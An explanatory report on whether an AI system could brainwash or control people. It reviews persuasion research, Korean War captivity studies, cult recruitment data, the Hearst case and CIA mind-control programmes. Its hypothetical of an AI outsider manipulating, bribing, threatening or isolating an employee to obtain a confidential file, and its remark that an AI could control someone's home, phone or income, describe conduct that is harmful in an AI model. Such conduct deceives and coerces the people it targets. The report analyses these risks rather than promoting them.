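# Can an AI system brainwash or control people? The evidence on persuasion, hypnosis, drugs and coercion

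## What would count as controlling a person

Brainwashing supposedly replaces a person's beliefs and loyalties by outside force, so that the person obeys without further pressure. The idea dates from the early Cold War, and people have since applied it to prison camps, religious movements, political parties and, recently, artificial intelligence. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text and can talk with millions of people at once. The current worry is that such a system could gain lasting control over what people do, so that they serve it against their own judgement.

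On the evidence so far, an AI system probably can't control people by talking to them. Nobody has demonstrated a method, whether interrogation, hypnosis, drugs or conversation, that gives its user lasting control over most of the people they choose to target. Language models can change some beliefs and prompt some acts, but that is less than lasting control. An AI system would be more likely to get obedience through older methods such as pay, threats, lies and control of someone's surroundings, which can all get people to do things without changing their minds first.

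### Six ways to get a confidential file

Suppose Maria, who works for an engineering firm, passes a confidential design file to an outsider, who could be a person or an AI system. Whether this counts as control depends on how the outsider got her to do it.

In the simplest version, the outsider shows her evidence that the design has a dangerous fault. She thinks it over and decides the public should know. This is persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them while leaving them free to refuse.

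In another version, the outsider poses as a colleague who will lose his job without the file, and makes her feel guilty until she sends it. This is manipulation, influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons. Philosophers have trouble defining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their definitions into three groups: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure that falls short of coercion. Each leaves out some cases. Trickery, for example, doesn't cover a teenager who openly nags for a phone, or peer pressure that involves no lies. Joel Rudinow's 1978 definition works better because it counts influence as manipulation if the manipulator either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness.

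AI researchers often define persuasion more broadly. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, count manipulation as a kind of persuasion, partly because a person or model told to change someone's mind will probably mix fair and unfair arguments. So when researchers report that a language model "persuaded" people in a trial, the figure may include people the model misled.

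The outsider could also pay Maria, who already wanted money. That would be an incentive, which is a reward or penalty that makes an act worth doing given the person's existing aims. Or the outsider could use coercion, which means getting someone to act by threatening or inflicting harm, for example by threatening to hurt her brother.

An offer makes someone better off and a threat makes them worse off, so the line between those two depends on what you compare their situation with. In *Coercion*, the philosopher Maximilian Kiener describes how Robert Nozick chose the comparison in 1969. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Nozick called it a threat because the slave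 would prefer the second comparison. Other philosophers think that genuine offers can coerce too. In Zimmerman's example, an employer offers someone a badly paid job while preventing them from looking for work elsewhere. By that reasoning, an AI system that paid Maria would be offering an incentive, but one that first got her blacklisted across her industry and then paid her would be doing something much closer to coercion.

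A slower method is environmental control, which means controlling a person's information, company, movement, sleep and livelihood so that complying is easiest. Here the outsider moves Maria into a flat he owns, reads her messages, drives away her friends and keeps her short of sleep. By the time he asks for the file, handing it over is the simplest way to get through the day. Kiener notes that confinement can make prisoners feel unable to refuse anything a guard asks. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called the extreme form "milieu control", which Smithsonian magazine's *The True Story of Brainwashing and How It Shaped America* describes as absolute power over a person's surroundings.

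To brainwash Maria, the outsider would somehow have to rebuild her loyalties so that she handed over this file, and the next one, with no argument, lie, payment, threat or locked door to keep her doing so. Philosophers who write about free will use similar cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "global manipulation", meaning the reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states. They usually imagine it happening through supernatural intervention, direct engineering of the brain or a radical programme of indoctrination. These are thought experiments, so philosophers can use them without showing that the methods work.

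### Where the word came from and why scholars dispute it

Edward Hunter, an American journalist with a background in intelligence work, popularized the word "brainwashing". On 24 September 1950 the Miami Daily News ran his article on the "brain-washing" tactics that he said were forcing Chinese people into the Communist Party, and he published a book in 1951. He wrote that the process would "change a mind radically so that its owner becomes a living puppet". The word became widely used a few years later, when American prisoners of the Korean War confessed to crimes they had not committed. In the House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Communist Psychological Warfare (Brainwashing)* (1958), Hunter told congressional staff that Communist warfare aimed to capture people's minds intact.

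Hunter also claimed to have been the first to write the word in any language, which was false. The legal historian Ryan Mitchell, in Made in China Journal's *China and the Political Myth of 'Brainwashing'*, traces the Chinese phrase *xinao*, "wash the brain", to reformers of the 1890s and 1900s who wanted their country to modernise. An 1899 essay called for washing the filth of millennia out of the nation's brains. In a 1904 science-fiction story, the heroine opens "brain-washing institutes" to awaken her compatriots. The phrase meant something like enlightenment, and Mitchell found no sign that it named any particular technique of indoctrination. Fred Shapiro (2014), in *Antedating of "Brainwashing"*, reports an earlier English use too, from early 1950, in which "brain washing" meant publicly confessing one's faults. Daniel Pick, in *The history of brainwashing*, says that Hunter "first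 popularised" the term, which seems right.

The word "brainwashing" may not name anything distinct. In *Brainwashing*, the psychologist Edgar Schein called it a colloquial term for Communist efforts to win allegiance by coercive means. He said others had stretched it to cover any technique for manipulating thought or action against a person's will or knowledge. A reviewer in the CIA's *Review Coercive Persuasion* considered the term a misnomer. The reviewer said the Chinese methods had grown out of party practice, national institutions and police procedure, and saw no evidence that psychologists or other scientists had played a significant part in designing them.

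Scholars of religion are harsher. Massimo Introvigne, in *Brainwashing*, argues that the concept is circular. Its proponents say that a group is a cult because it brainwashes people, and claim to know that it brainwashes people because nobody would otherwise hold such strange beliefs. (Introvigne is a party to this dispute, having spent years opposing the anticult movement.) In *The Brainwashing Myth*, published by Alternative Considerations of Jonestown & Peoples Temple, a religious studies scholar adds that people only use the word for groups they disapprove of, and that we call it basic training when an army teaches recruits to kill. Both objections damage the word as most people use it, but they do much less damage to a claim that a specific programme has a specific effect, because that claim can be tested.

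In *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, the sociologists Kent and Lindquist (2020) attribute part of the dispute to confusion between two meanings of "brainwashing". The word can mean a programme of harsh punishment, forced confession, isolation, hard labour and intense study of doctrine, or the mental state that such a programme supposedly produces. An organisation might well run the programme without permanently transforming anyone, so proof that the programme existed does not show that it worked.

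Thomas Robbins and Dick Anthony objected that talk of brainwashing assumes its victims have lost their free will, a philosophical assumption that no observation could refute. Benjamin Zablocki, who defended the concept, replied that it has nothing to do with free will, and that brainwashed people are unfree only in the sense that society constrains all of us. His reply removes the untestable assumption but makes it hard to distinguish brainwashing from strong social pressure. Janja Lalich, a sociologist and former member of a political cult, takes a middle position called "bounded choice", in which members still choose and are still responsible, but only within a narrow range that the group has fixed. Scholars on both sides have also testified as expert witnesses in court, which probably made agreement harder.

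The historian Rebecca Lemov still finds the word "brainwashing" useful. In the Harvard Gazette's *Brainwashing?*, she describes the common thread as coercion combined with persuasion, and sees elements of it in social media and AI companions. That may fairly describe some methods, but it groups a person scrolling through a feed with a prisoner who has not slept for days, even though the person scrolling can walk away far more easily.

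### A standard for durable control

It is safer to judge control by its results than by the name of the method. As a working standard, durable control means that the controller picks the act, the person does it against their own judgement or interest, the behaviour continues after the controller stops, and the method works on most of the targets the controller chooses. This standard was devised for this report and has no official standing in psychology or law. Someone else could reasonably choose a less demanding one.

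A person must meet all four parts of the standard to count as controlled. A loyal volunteer might knock on doors for a political campaign every weekend, on streets the organiser picks, and keep going for years even when nobody is checking. She doesn't meet the second part, because she thinks the cause is right and the work worth doing. Without that part, she would count as controlled, and so would committed nurses, monks and football supporters.

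The volunteer's case also shows a weakness in the standard. If an outsider had replaced someone's judgement, that person would sincerely agree with the orders and sound exactly like her. Kent and Lindquist quote the sociologist Eileen Barker, who was struck by how often members of strict groups insisted that they felt freer than before they joined. This is why the standard mentions interest as well as judgement. An observer can ask whether the act makes the person lose their savings, health, liberty or family. This test is imperfect because many people give up money and safety for causes they knowingly chose, and outside observers will be unable to decide some cases.

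Bribing a clerk also falls short of controlling him, but for a different reason. Someone pays him each month to stamp permits that he knows he should reject. The briber chooses the act, and the clerk does it against his own judgement of what is right. But he does it only while he is paid, and he stops when the money stops unless someone else pays him. The permits may still do terrible damage.

If a man changes his vote after a long conversation with a chatbot and votes the same way four years later, the conversation has had a real and lasting effect. But the chatbot's operator can't then make him quit his job or hand over his car keys, and he may switch back if he learns something new about the party. Picking the act has to mean being able to name a further act and get the person to do it.

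The last requirement, that the method work on chosen targets, is meant to exclude results that come from luck or self-selection. A fraudster who writes to a million people and empties the accounts of 200 could not have said beforehand who those 200 would be. This is the most debatable of the four requirements, because some attackers don't need to choose their target. If an attacker needs any one insider at a firm of 10,000 employees, a method that works on one person in a thousand is enough, since it should yield about ten. So a method can be dangerous even if it falls far short of durable control.

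### How to read the experiments

Changing a person's belief, getting them to perform a single act and controlling them over time are different things, and evidence that one is possible is not evidence that the others are. Experiments mostly test the first two.

In a typical trial, researchers recruit 2,000 people and randomly split them into two equal groups. One group talks to a chatbot that argues for a new tax, and the other, the control group, talks to a chatbot about gardening. Everyone then rates their support for the tax from 0 to 100. If the tax group averages 54 and the control group averages 50, the average effect is 4 percentage points (pp), the unit for a difference between two percentages or between two scores on a 0 to 100 scale. Researchers need the control group because people answer the same question differently on different days, and news during the study can also change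 their opinions.

Group size also matters. If individual scores have a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 25 points, then with 1,000 people in each group, luck alone would rarely produce a gap wider than about 2 points, so a gap of 4 probably reflects a real effect. With 100 people in each group, luck could easily produce a gap of 6, so a gap of 4 would be very weak evidence of one.

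An average shift of 4 points among 1,000 people could mean that everyone moved by 4 points, which nobody would call control. It could also mean that 950 people did not move at all and 50 moved by 80 points, say from 10 to 90 (50 × 80 ÷ 1,000 = 4). In the second case, the chatbot has reversed 50 people's opinions. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to look at the spread of the scores, or measure each person before and after and compare the largest changes with those in the control group. An average can also hide people who moved the other way because the chatbot annoyed them.

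For acts, the researchers count how many people in each group do them. If 200 people in the control group sign a petition and 240 in the tax group do, the effect is again 4 pp, from 20% to 24%. This could also be correctly reported as a 20% increase. The conversation produced about 40 extra signatures, and the other 200 people would have signed anyway.

Finally, a follow-up means contacting the same people later without trying to persuade them again. If the gap has shrunk from 4 points to 2 after a month, half the average effect remains. The number of people who respond the second time matters, because those who disliked the chatbot may be the ones who didn't reply.

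Little of this helps with the oldest evidence, which concerns captivity. Researchers cannot randomly assign volunteers to a year of imprisonment and threats, so what we know about the effects of captivity comes mainly from people who lived through it. Without a control group, we cannot tell what they would otherwise have believed or done.

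## What captivity and group pressure did to prisoners and converts

The evidence for brainwashing comes mainly from two groups that Chinese and North Korean Communists held captive in the early 1950s. The new Chinese government arrested several hundred Western missionaries, businessmen and professionals, and Communist forces captured several thousand United Nations troops in the Korean War. Some of the civilians later arrived in Hong Kong praising their jailers, and some captured airmen confessed to germ warfare they had never carried out.

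The CIA wanted to know how the captors had done it, and also began its own mind-control experiments in response. According to Bryn Mawr College's *Intelligence & Warfare*, the agency commissioned a report from two Cornell physicians, Harold Wolff and Lawrence Hinkle, who finished it in April 1956. *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (Hinkle and Wolff, 1956), the version they published that year, drew on medical and psychiatric examinations of recently released prisoners, some of whom they observed for weeks. They concluded that the captors had refined ordinary police methods, many of them older than the Russian Revolution.

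### From the isolation cell to the group cell

In the Soviet system, which the Chinese adapted, an important suspect began alone in a cell about ten feet by six. He had nothing to read and the guards would not talk to him. They kept the light on all night, and woke him if he turned his face away from it or put his hands under the blanket. For a few weeks he was anxious and restless. After four to six weeks he typically sat staring, no longer cared whether he was clean, and did whatever the guards told him. The guards had seen this so often that they recognised each stage. But some prisoners broke down within days, and others kept their self-control for months. Those who went through isolation a second time nearly always coped better.

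If isolation wasn't enough, the officer in charge could cut the prisoner's sleep or food, or keep the cell too hot or too cold. The police maintained that none of this was torture, but Hinkle and Wolff said it was.

By this stage the prisoner badly wanted to talk to someone, and the interrogator was the only person available. The interrogator listened to his life story, gave him tea and cigarettes when he cooperated, and turned hostile when he didn't. A confused and exhausted prisoner might no longer be able to tell what had happened from what could have happened, and might invent details for any story the interrogator suggested. The interrogator also made confessing easier by usually asking the prisoner only to agree that something he had really done was criminal. Several of the Westerners in China, for example, had described economic conditions in letters, which counted as espionage under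 Communist law. When Chinese interrogators demanded plainly absurd confessions, prisoners usually balked, and tended to retract whatever they had signed.

Soviet police mostly wanted a confession to use at a trial. Chinese officials also wanted to reform the prisoner, through a programme they called thought reform. They moved him into a crowded cell with about eight other prisoners, most of whom had already confessed and were further along in their studies. Formal lectures could take up 56 hours a week, and group discussion and self-criticism filled the rest of the day. Everyone had to give an opinion, and cellmates criticised anyone who repeated the official line without conviction. In sessions known as "struggle", they stood around a man who had not confessed properly and shouted at him for hours. Other prisoners did most of the beating, because prison rules forbade the guards to do it.

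Schein, the psychologist who preferred the label "coercive persuasion", divided the process into two phases. In "unfreezing", the prison wore down the prisoner's strength, his ties to other people and his opinion of himself. In "changing", he found that he could end his misery by judging himself as his cellmates did. Schein thought the turning point usually came when the prisoner realised that some of his cellmates were sincere and trying to help him. He felt guilty for hating them and began to see why they thought him guilty. They could find fault with almost anything, including how much room he took up while he slept, which they saw as a sign of bourgeois selfishness.

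The camps for prisoners of war in North Korea used a looser version of this programme. More than 40% of the prisoners died within six months, mostly in the first winter, from hunger, cold, untreated wounds and disease. After that, small rewards mattered a great deal. Camp staff gave cooperative men extra food, fresh fruit, cigarettes, more freedom to move about and a peace dove to wear on the lapel. They also offered food as a prize for essays in the camp newspaper, and the most pro-Communist essay always won. To stop the men from organising, they separated the officers from the other men, recruited informers and withheld most of the mail. Their lectures were less effective and sometimes plainly wrong, as when one speaker told a roomful of Americans that very few of them owned cars.

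### Who collaborated, who professed belief and who kept it

Many of these prisoners collaborated. Schein found estimates for captured Americans ranging from 10% to 70%, depending on whether they counted small acts such as signing a peace petition. He considered the figures close to meaningless because the men often couldn't tell what would count as helping the enemy. He was much more certain about their beliefs, and reported virtually no ideological conversion among the prisoners of war.

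The figures for airmen are firmer. Hinkle and Wolff report that interrogators in North Korea pressed 78 of them to confess to germ warfare, using beatings, mock firing squads and water-soaked holes in the ground. Thirty-eight confessed and 40 did not. Some men held out through months of brutality, while others gave in after hardly a threat. Air Force researchers found no pattern by rank, education, religion, region or length of service. So even with complete physical control over a particular airman, a captor had roughly an even chance of getting a confession.

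In *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), the sociologist Albert Biderman studied the 235 Air Force men whom the Chinese returned. About half had faced attempts to extort false confessions. According to Biderman, the Chinese ideally wanted a prisoner to describe his invented crimes in detail, blame them on a political conspiracy, repent and thank his captors for enlightening him. Few of the airmen went through the full process, and none of those who did behaved that way. Most of the men under heavy pressure partly complied, for example by writing a confession but refusing to sign it, or by filling it with obvious contradictions. Biderman remarked that one could truthfully say either that all of them had resisted or that all of them had complied.

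The civilians came closer to the popular picture of brainwashing. Hinkle and Wolff studied people whom the press had described as brainwashed, and found that they did profess Communist beliefs after their release. Some went on calling themselves spies for a while. But they had much in common before their arrest. They had rebelled against their parents' way of life, had few friends in their home countries and spoke fluent Chinese. Most had sympathised with socialism for years, and they had turned down the chance to leave China after the revolution. In prison they committed themselves to ideas that most of them already liked. They remained openly pro-Communist for up to several months, and then most of them gradually returned to roughly their earlier views.

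A few people kept the belief for longer. Schein guessed that no more than about 50 Westerners had gone through thought reform at full strength, and almost all the successful cases came from a single Peking prison with unusually skilled staff. Several of the Americans among them later wondered how they could have believed what they had said, and several others wavered between the two sides. But several still believed that they had been guilty and that the Chinese had treated them leniently, even when people in the United States were hostile to this view. These last cases are the best evidence in this literature that captivity can permanently change a mind, but there are very few of them, and they took years of imprisonment to produce.

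The most famous cases were the 21 American prisoners of war who refused to go home. Lemov recounts that Allen Dulles, then director of the CIA, declared that the Communists had converted them against their will. About 4,400 American prisoners went home, so fewer than one in 200 stayed. Hinkle and Wolff thought that few of the 21 had any real interest in Communism. Their fellow prisoners had mostly regarded them as informers, and they expected to face charges in the United States, while the Chinese promised them education and a better living. Their fear was reasonable, since some of the men who went home received long prison sentences, according to the Society for Military Psychology's *Spotlight on History*. Some of the 21 later returned to the United States when life in China turned out worse than promised.

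### How environmental control works

Biderman summarised the captors' methods for making prisoners compliant under eight headings. Together they give a fairly complete description of environmental control.

| Measure | What captors did | Likely effect on the prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Held him alone, or cut a small group off from everyone else | Lost the support of others and came to depend on the interrogator |
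| Monopolised attention | Kept him in a bare cell with constant light or darkness | Thought about little except his own predicament |
| Exhaustion | Cut food and sleep; questioned him for long periods | Had less strength to resist |
| Threats | Spoke of death, endless isolation or harm to his family | Felt anxious and hopeless |
| Occasional favours | Made promises or became suddenly friendly | Had a reason to comply and couldn't get used to hardship |
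| Shows of total power | Acted as if they knew everything and his cooperation was certain | Thought resistance was futile |
| Degradation | Kept him filthy, insulted him and denied him privacy | Found that resisting cost more self-respect than giving in |
| Trivial demands | Enforced minute rules and made him write constantly | Got into the habit of obeying |

Biderman deliberately left physical torture off the list. Interrogators who used violence to extort a confession were particularly likely to fail, although the fear of violence helped them. The airmen found forced standing worse than blows. A man told to stand at attention for days seems to be hurting himself, so he uses up his will fighting his own body. While he stands, he also assumes that the interrogator could do something worse, which often wasn't true.

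Isolation makes people miserable, and it also keeps them from checking doubtful decisions with someone else, as they normally would. Prisoners who suspected that their friends were informers couldn't ask them for advice, and Schein thought that much of their collaboration was unwitting or came from very poor foresight. Robert Jay Lifton, the psychiatrist who wrote about "milieu control", added other features in his 1961 book on thought reform, including constant confession and a special vocabulary that cuts arguments short.

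Obedience was also much easier to get than belief. Biderman distinguished between making a prisoner compliant and teaching him how to comply. The teaching took up much of the time because Chinese interrogators expected prisoners to work out for themselves what a repentant criminal would say. North Korean interrogators who simply told airmen what to say got false confessions faster. Someone who only needs a signature or a confidential file doesn't need to change the person's politics.

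The effects of this treatment mostly faded after prisoners were released, which suggests that it had not replaced their judgement. Hinkle and Wolff describe how released prisoners talked to old friends, read back issues of magazines and compared what they found with what their captors had taught them. Within months most had returned to roughly their earlier beliefs, and many were bitterly anti-Communist. Schein explained the exceptions by arguing that new attitudes last when they fit a person's other values and when people at home support them.

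A language model that only talks to someone has very few of these measures available. It can flatter, threaten and make demands, but it can't keep a person awake or stop them from phoning a friend. To do that, it would have to control the person's home, phone or income, or get other people to do so.

The prison studies have serious weaknesses as evidence because they lacked a control group and the researchers chose unusual people. For *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Inge Schneier and Curtis Barker didn't seek a representative sample. They looked for Americans who had gone through thought reform at full force, and interviewed them to see what they believed three to five years later. Lifton, who had earlier described the civilians' experiences in *Chinese Communist "Thought Reform"* (1957), interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese for his book, mostly people who had reached Hong Kong.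 Such samples can show how the process worked on some people, but not how often it worked.

Former prisoners also had reasons to distort their accounts. A soldier facing charges would have wanted to say either that the pressure was irresistible or that he had resisted it. Praising Communism was also risky in 1950s America, so some who seemed to have recovered may have kept quiet about views they still held. Hinkle and Wolff noticed that most returned prisoners voiced any remaining pro-Communist views only in private. The studies may therefore make conversion look more temporary than it was.

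### Recruits to the Unification Church

In the 1970s the argument about brainwashing moved from prisons to new religious movements, especially the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon had founded in South Korea. The church recruited young people through residential workshops, and many parents believed that a weekend there had brainwashed their children. Recruits are easier to study than prisoners because a researcher can count everyone who attends a workshop, including those who leave.

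The British sociologist Eileen Barker studied members of the Unification Church for *The making of a moonie* (Barker, 1984). It took her about two years to get access on her own terms, which included independent funding and a full list of British members (Barker, 2011). She picked interviewees from the list at random and talked to most of them for eight hours or more. She also gave questionnaires to members and to control groups of non-members, and lived in the movement's centres for days or weeks at a time.

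According to a review of her book in The Spectator (1984), 10% of the people who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Marc Galanter's *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980) found something similar in the church's 21-day programme. After the first two days, 71% of the guests dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who dropped out late in the programme.

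These numbers rule out an irresistible technique. If the workshops could convert anyone the recruiters chose, they would not have lost nine guests in ten, and most who joined would not have stopped being full-time members so soon. Still, 4% is a lot for one weekend when joining means giving up a career to work for a church. Some of the 40 might have joined another demanding group if they had never met this one, but neither study can show how many.

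### The dispute over cults and the American Psychological Association

The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer became the best-known advocate of the view that cults brainwash people. She and Schein had tested returned prisoners of war in the 1950s, and she argued that groups could use deception and social pressure to achieve much of what the camps had achieved with guards. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who also defended the concept of brainwashing, argued that it mainly makes leaving emotionally hard for existing members, so recruitment figures are the wrong test of it.

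Barker's figures count against Singer's view more than against Zablocki's. They show that most guests didn't join and that many members left, but not what happened to the members who stayed for decades. Dick Anthony made a different objection, that the prisoner studies had found plenty of forced compliance but very little conversion, and so could not support the claim that groups convert people without force. The evidence from the camps supports him. This doesn't mean that such groups are harmless, or that members who have cut off their families and given away their savings can easily leave.

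Both sides have claimed the backing of the American Psychological Association (APA), the main professional body for American psychologists. CESNUR is a research centre on new religions that sides with the critics of brainwashing theory. According to its *Liar, Liar*, the APA agreed in 1983 to set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. Singer chaired it. An APA board received the task force's report in the autumn of 1986 and at first seemed fairly pleased. Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, told the task force that most board members thought the report was good, though some had mixed feelings about its narrow scope.

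Meanwhile, two former members, David Molko and Tracy Leal, were suing the Unification Church in California. In February 1987 the APA signed a brief in the case criticising the brainwashing theory behind their claims. It moved to withdraw from the case the following month, according to a list of documents published by CESNUR.

In a memo of 11 May 1987, a board of the American Psychological Association said it could not accept the report by Singer's task force because the report lacked the "scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" the association required. Two outside experts and two board members had reviewed it. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

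The memo therefore rejected a particular report and left open whether brainwashing exists. Later writers have overstated what it rejected. ICSA's *Mind Control in New Religious Movements*, published by an association critical of cults, quotes an article on CESNUR's website claiming that the APA had found the theories themselves unscientific. *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements* (Amitrani and Di Marzio, 1998) reproduces the same memo as CESNUR, so the dispute is about what it means. Singer's supporters can fairly say that the APA never declared brainwashing a myth, but they can't claim the APA's support, because its reviewers judged their best case inadequate.

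### Patty Hearst

The case of Patricia Hearst, a granddaughter of the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst, is the hardest to explain if captivity produces only grudging obedience. In February 1974, when she was 19, a small armed group called the Symbionese Liberation Army kidnapped her from her home in Berkeley. Her captors kept her blindfolded in a closet for weeks and abused and indoctrinated her. In April security cameras filmed her carrying a gun during the group's robbery of a San Francisco bank. A month later, she was waiting alone in a van when two members got into a struggle outside a sporting-goods shop in Los Angeles. She could have driven away, but she fired at the shop, and the two members escaped.

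Lemov, the historian who considers brainwashing real, thinks Hearst's case is an example of it. At the 1976 trial, four experts said that Hearst's captors had done to her what the Communists had done to prisoners in Korea. Hearst said of her captors, "I accommodated my thoughts to coincide with theirs." Lemov thinks Hearst couldn't survive by pretending to be a soldier and had to become one, which made her look like a volunteer. Lemov calls this the paradox of brainwashing, that it "hides itself in plain sight". She also argues that brainwashing works on emotions more than ideas, so intelligence gives no protection.

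Lemov is probably right that pretending is hard to keep up under constant watch, and the people in a Chinese group cell could usually spot it. But her paradox makes brainwashing very difficult to test. If unwilling obedience counts as coercion and willing obedience counts as brainwashing, then nothing a captive does while still with the group could count against the theory. The 40 airmen who never confessed are also evidence against her claim that nothing protects people.

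A better test is how captives behave once they are away from their captors, but Hearst's case is unclear on this point. She spent well over a year on the run with surviving members of the group and their helpers, and had many chances to leave. She said that she had feared both the group and the police. Her fear of the police had some basis, since six members had died in a shootout with Los Angeles police the day after the shooting at the shop. When the FBI arrested her in September 1975, she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla". Over the following months, back in contact with her family and lawyers, she renounced the group, and a jury later convicted her. One would expect her to renounce the group if her loyalty had depended on her surroundings, but the prospect of a long prison sentence also gave her a strong reason to do so.

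## What the CIA's declassified mind-control research found

Communist captors needed guards, cells and weeks or months to break down a prisoner. The CIA hoped that drugs, hypnosis or electric shocks would work faster. From 1950 until the 1960s, it paid for experiments on prisoners, psychiatric patients, suspected spies and people who did not know they were taking part. Its staff found ways to make people talk, forget, fall ill and behave strangely, but the surviving records do not show that they could make someone carry out orders afterwards.

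Much of the published evidence comes from two sources. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977) contains testimony about files the CIA had just found, along with a chapter from an earlier Senate investigation. The National Security Archive (2024), a research library at George Washington University, has since published more than 1,200 documents. Most of them came from John Marks, a former State Department official who made the first freedom-of-information requests on the subject.

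### From BLUEBIRD to MKULTRA

The research began before the Korean War broke out in June 1950. In 1947 the US Navy started Project CHATTER, which looked for drugs that would make people talk, after reports that the Soviet Union had achieved "amazing results" with them. In April 1950 the CIA's director authorised $65,515 for Project BLUEBIRD. The planners wanted interrogation teams made up of a psychiatrist, a hypnotist and a polygraph technician, who would pretend to be giving ordinary lie-detector tests.

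According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, BLUEBIRD was partly defensive. The CIA wanted to stop enemies from extracting information from its staff or gaining control of them, and it hoped to find ways to improve memory. But it also wanted to investigate "the possibility of control of an individual by application of special interrogation techniques". BLUEBIRD teams experimented on detainees and suspected informants at secret sites in Japan and Germany.

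In August 1951 the CIA renamed the project ARTICHOKE. Staff proposed testing whether monotonous sounds, concussion, electroshock or induced sleep could help them gain hypnotic control of someone. At a 1952 meeting, CIA office heads agreed that ARTICHOKE's purpose was to find "means of control", a more ambitious goal than improving interrogations.

Officials justified this research by pointing to Communist work on mind control. The head of the CIA's medical staff wrote in 1952 that the Communists were using drugs, electric shocks and possibly hypnosis, and that it was hard not to become "rabid about our apparent laxity". The evidence was weaker than he suggested. American, British and Canadian intelligence officials had all agreed at an informal meeting in 1951 that neither the Soviets nor Western researchers had clearly made any revolutionary progress in mind control. They wanted more research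 anyway, because they thought even small gains would be worth the effort.

MKULTRA, the best-known programme, began in April 1953. It was mainly a way to fund secret research without the usual contracts and financial checks. Richard Helms, a senior official who later became the CIA's director, proposed it, and Sidney Gottlieb, a chemist, ran it. Helms wanted a chemical that would put a person into a temporary abnormal mental state that his staff could predict reasonably well for each individual. He thought it could help them discredit people, get information out of them and implant "suggestions and other forms of mental control".

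MKULTRA had 149 subprojects, but many had little to do with controlling anyone. Stansfield Turner, the CIA's director, sorted them for the Senate in 1977. The largest group was 56 studies of drugs and alcohol, six of which definitely used people who didn't know they were being tested. Another 23 subprojects dealt with motivation, defectors, training and the assessment of people's characters, and eight dealt with hypnosis. The rest included studies of sleep, extrasensory perception, crop sabotage and magicians' tricks that might help an agent slip something into a drink, as well as six subprojects that consisted of library searches and trips to conferences.

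The money went to researchers connected with 80 institutions, including 44 colleges and universities. Most of the researchers and institutions didn't know it came from the CIA.

### How some of the records survived

In January 1973 Gottlieb had the MKULTRA files destroyed on Helms's orders. There had never been many, because staff made a practice of not recording how they planned and approved their tests. When senators investigated in 1975, most of what they could learn came from a 1963 report by the CIA's inspector general.

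Seven boxes of files survived because a budget section had mistakenly filed them under its own name instead of the project's when it sent them to a records centre outside Washington in 1970. The people who destroyed the project's files in 1973 missed them, as did those who searched for records in 1975. In March 1977, Frank Laubinger, a CIA employee answering freedom-of-information requests, went through everything the branch had stored and found about 8,000 pages.

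These were finance folders, mostly vouchers and accounts with a few project proposals. They show much more about what the CIA paid for than about what it learned. Senators could tell that the agency had furnished a bedroom in San Francisco with red curtains and framed Toulouse-Lautrec posters, but not how many people had taken drugs there or what had happened to them.

### The claims of success

The most confident claim comes from a 1952 CIA Security Office memo on the interrogation of two Russian agents suspected of working for the other side. Officers told the men they were having a psychiatric and medical evaluation, then used drugs and hypnosis to induce regression, an apparent return to an earlier time in life. They also gave one man a posthypnotic suggestion, an instruction to be carried out after the session, and reported that he forgot everything. They gave the other heavy doses of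 sodium pentothal, a sedative, combined with a stimulant. The National Security Archive quotes the officers as calling the operations "entirely successful" and saying they had "demonstrated conclusively" that the method worked.

Two cases can't prove that. The officers were questioning the men because they didn't know whose side the men were on, so unless they had other evidence, they couldn't tell whether the answers were true. They didn't question similar suspects without drugs for comparison. The man who said he had forgotten everything may have been telling the truth, or he may have decided it was safer to say so. The office that ran the interrogations also told the CIA's director how well they had gone.

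Robert Williams, who ran ARTICHOKE for a time in the early 1950s, was much less impressed. He reported that his staff had not carried out planned field tests because the project's leaders lacked confidence in their existing techniques, and that they had found no significantly better ones. He had also repeatedly failed to recruit doctors.

When Allen Dulles, then the CIA's director, asked what the agency would get for helping to pay for a hospital wing at Georgetown University, Gottlieb's chemists listed 17 materials and methods they were still trying to develop. These included substances that would promote illogical thinking, alter someone's personality, cause amnesia, make hypnosis easier or produce "pure" euphoria with no let-down afterwards.

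The inspector general, John Earman, reviewed the results in 1963 and reported that by 1960 nobody at the CIA knew of a working truth serum, knockout pill, aphrodisiac or "recruitment pill". The last was presumably a drug that would make someone agree to become a spy, the closest thing on his list to controlling a person. He did see "real progress" in using drugs to support interrogation. By 1957 CIA officers had used six drugs in operations on 33 people, and the number had grown considerably by the time he wrote.

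Earman's judgement deserves more weight than the 1952 memo because he was reviewing ten years of other people's work and writing secretly to the director, so he had no public to reassure. But he could easily have missed something, because only two people in Gottlieb's division knew the whole programme, and they wrote down as little as possible. An inspection in 1957 had failed to discover the covert LSD tests.

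### Why making someone talk or forget is not control

The progress in interrogation was limited. In 1977 the CIA gave the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence a paper on "truth" drugs. The paper drew mainly on published studies of barbiturates, sedatives that at the right dose leave people half asleep but able to answer questions.

In one study, the psychiatrists Gerson and Victoroff gave the barbiturate sodium amytal to 17 soldiers facing charges at Fort Dix. Afterwards, nine admitted that their confessions were true and eight took theirs back. One soldier talked about a child who didn't exist. Another threatened to kill his stepfather, who had been dead for a year, and a third confessed to taking part in a robbery when he had only bought goods from the robbers. Sometimes the psychiatrists could separate truth from fantasy only by checking other sources.

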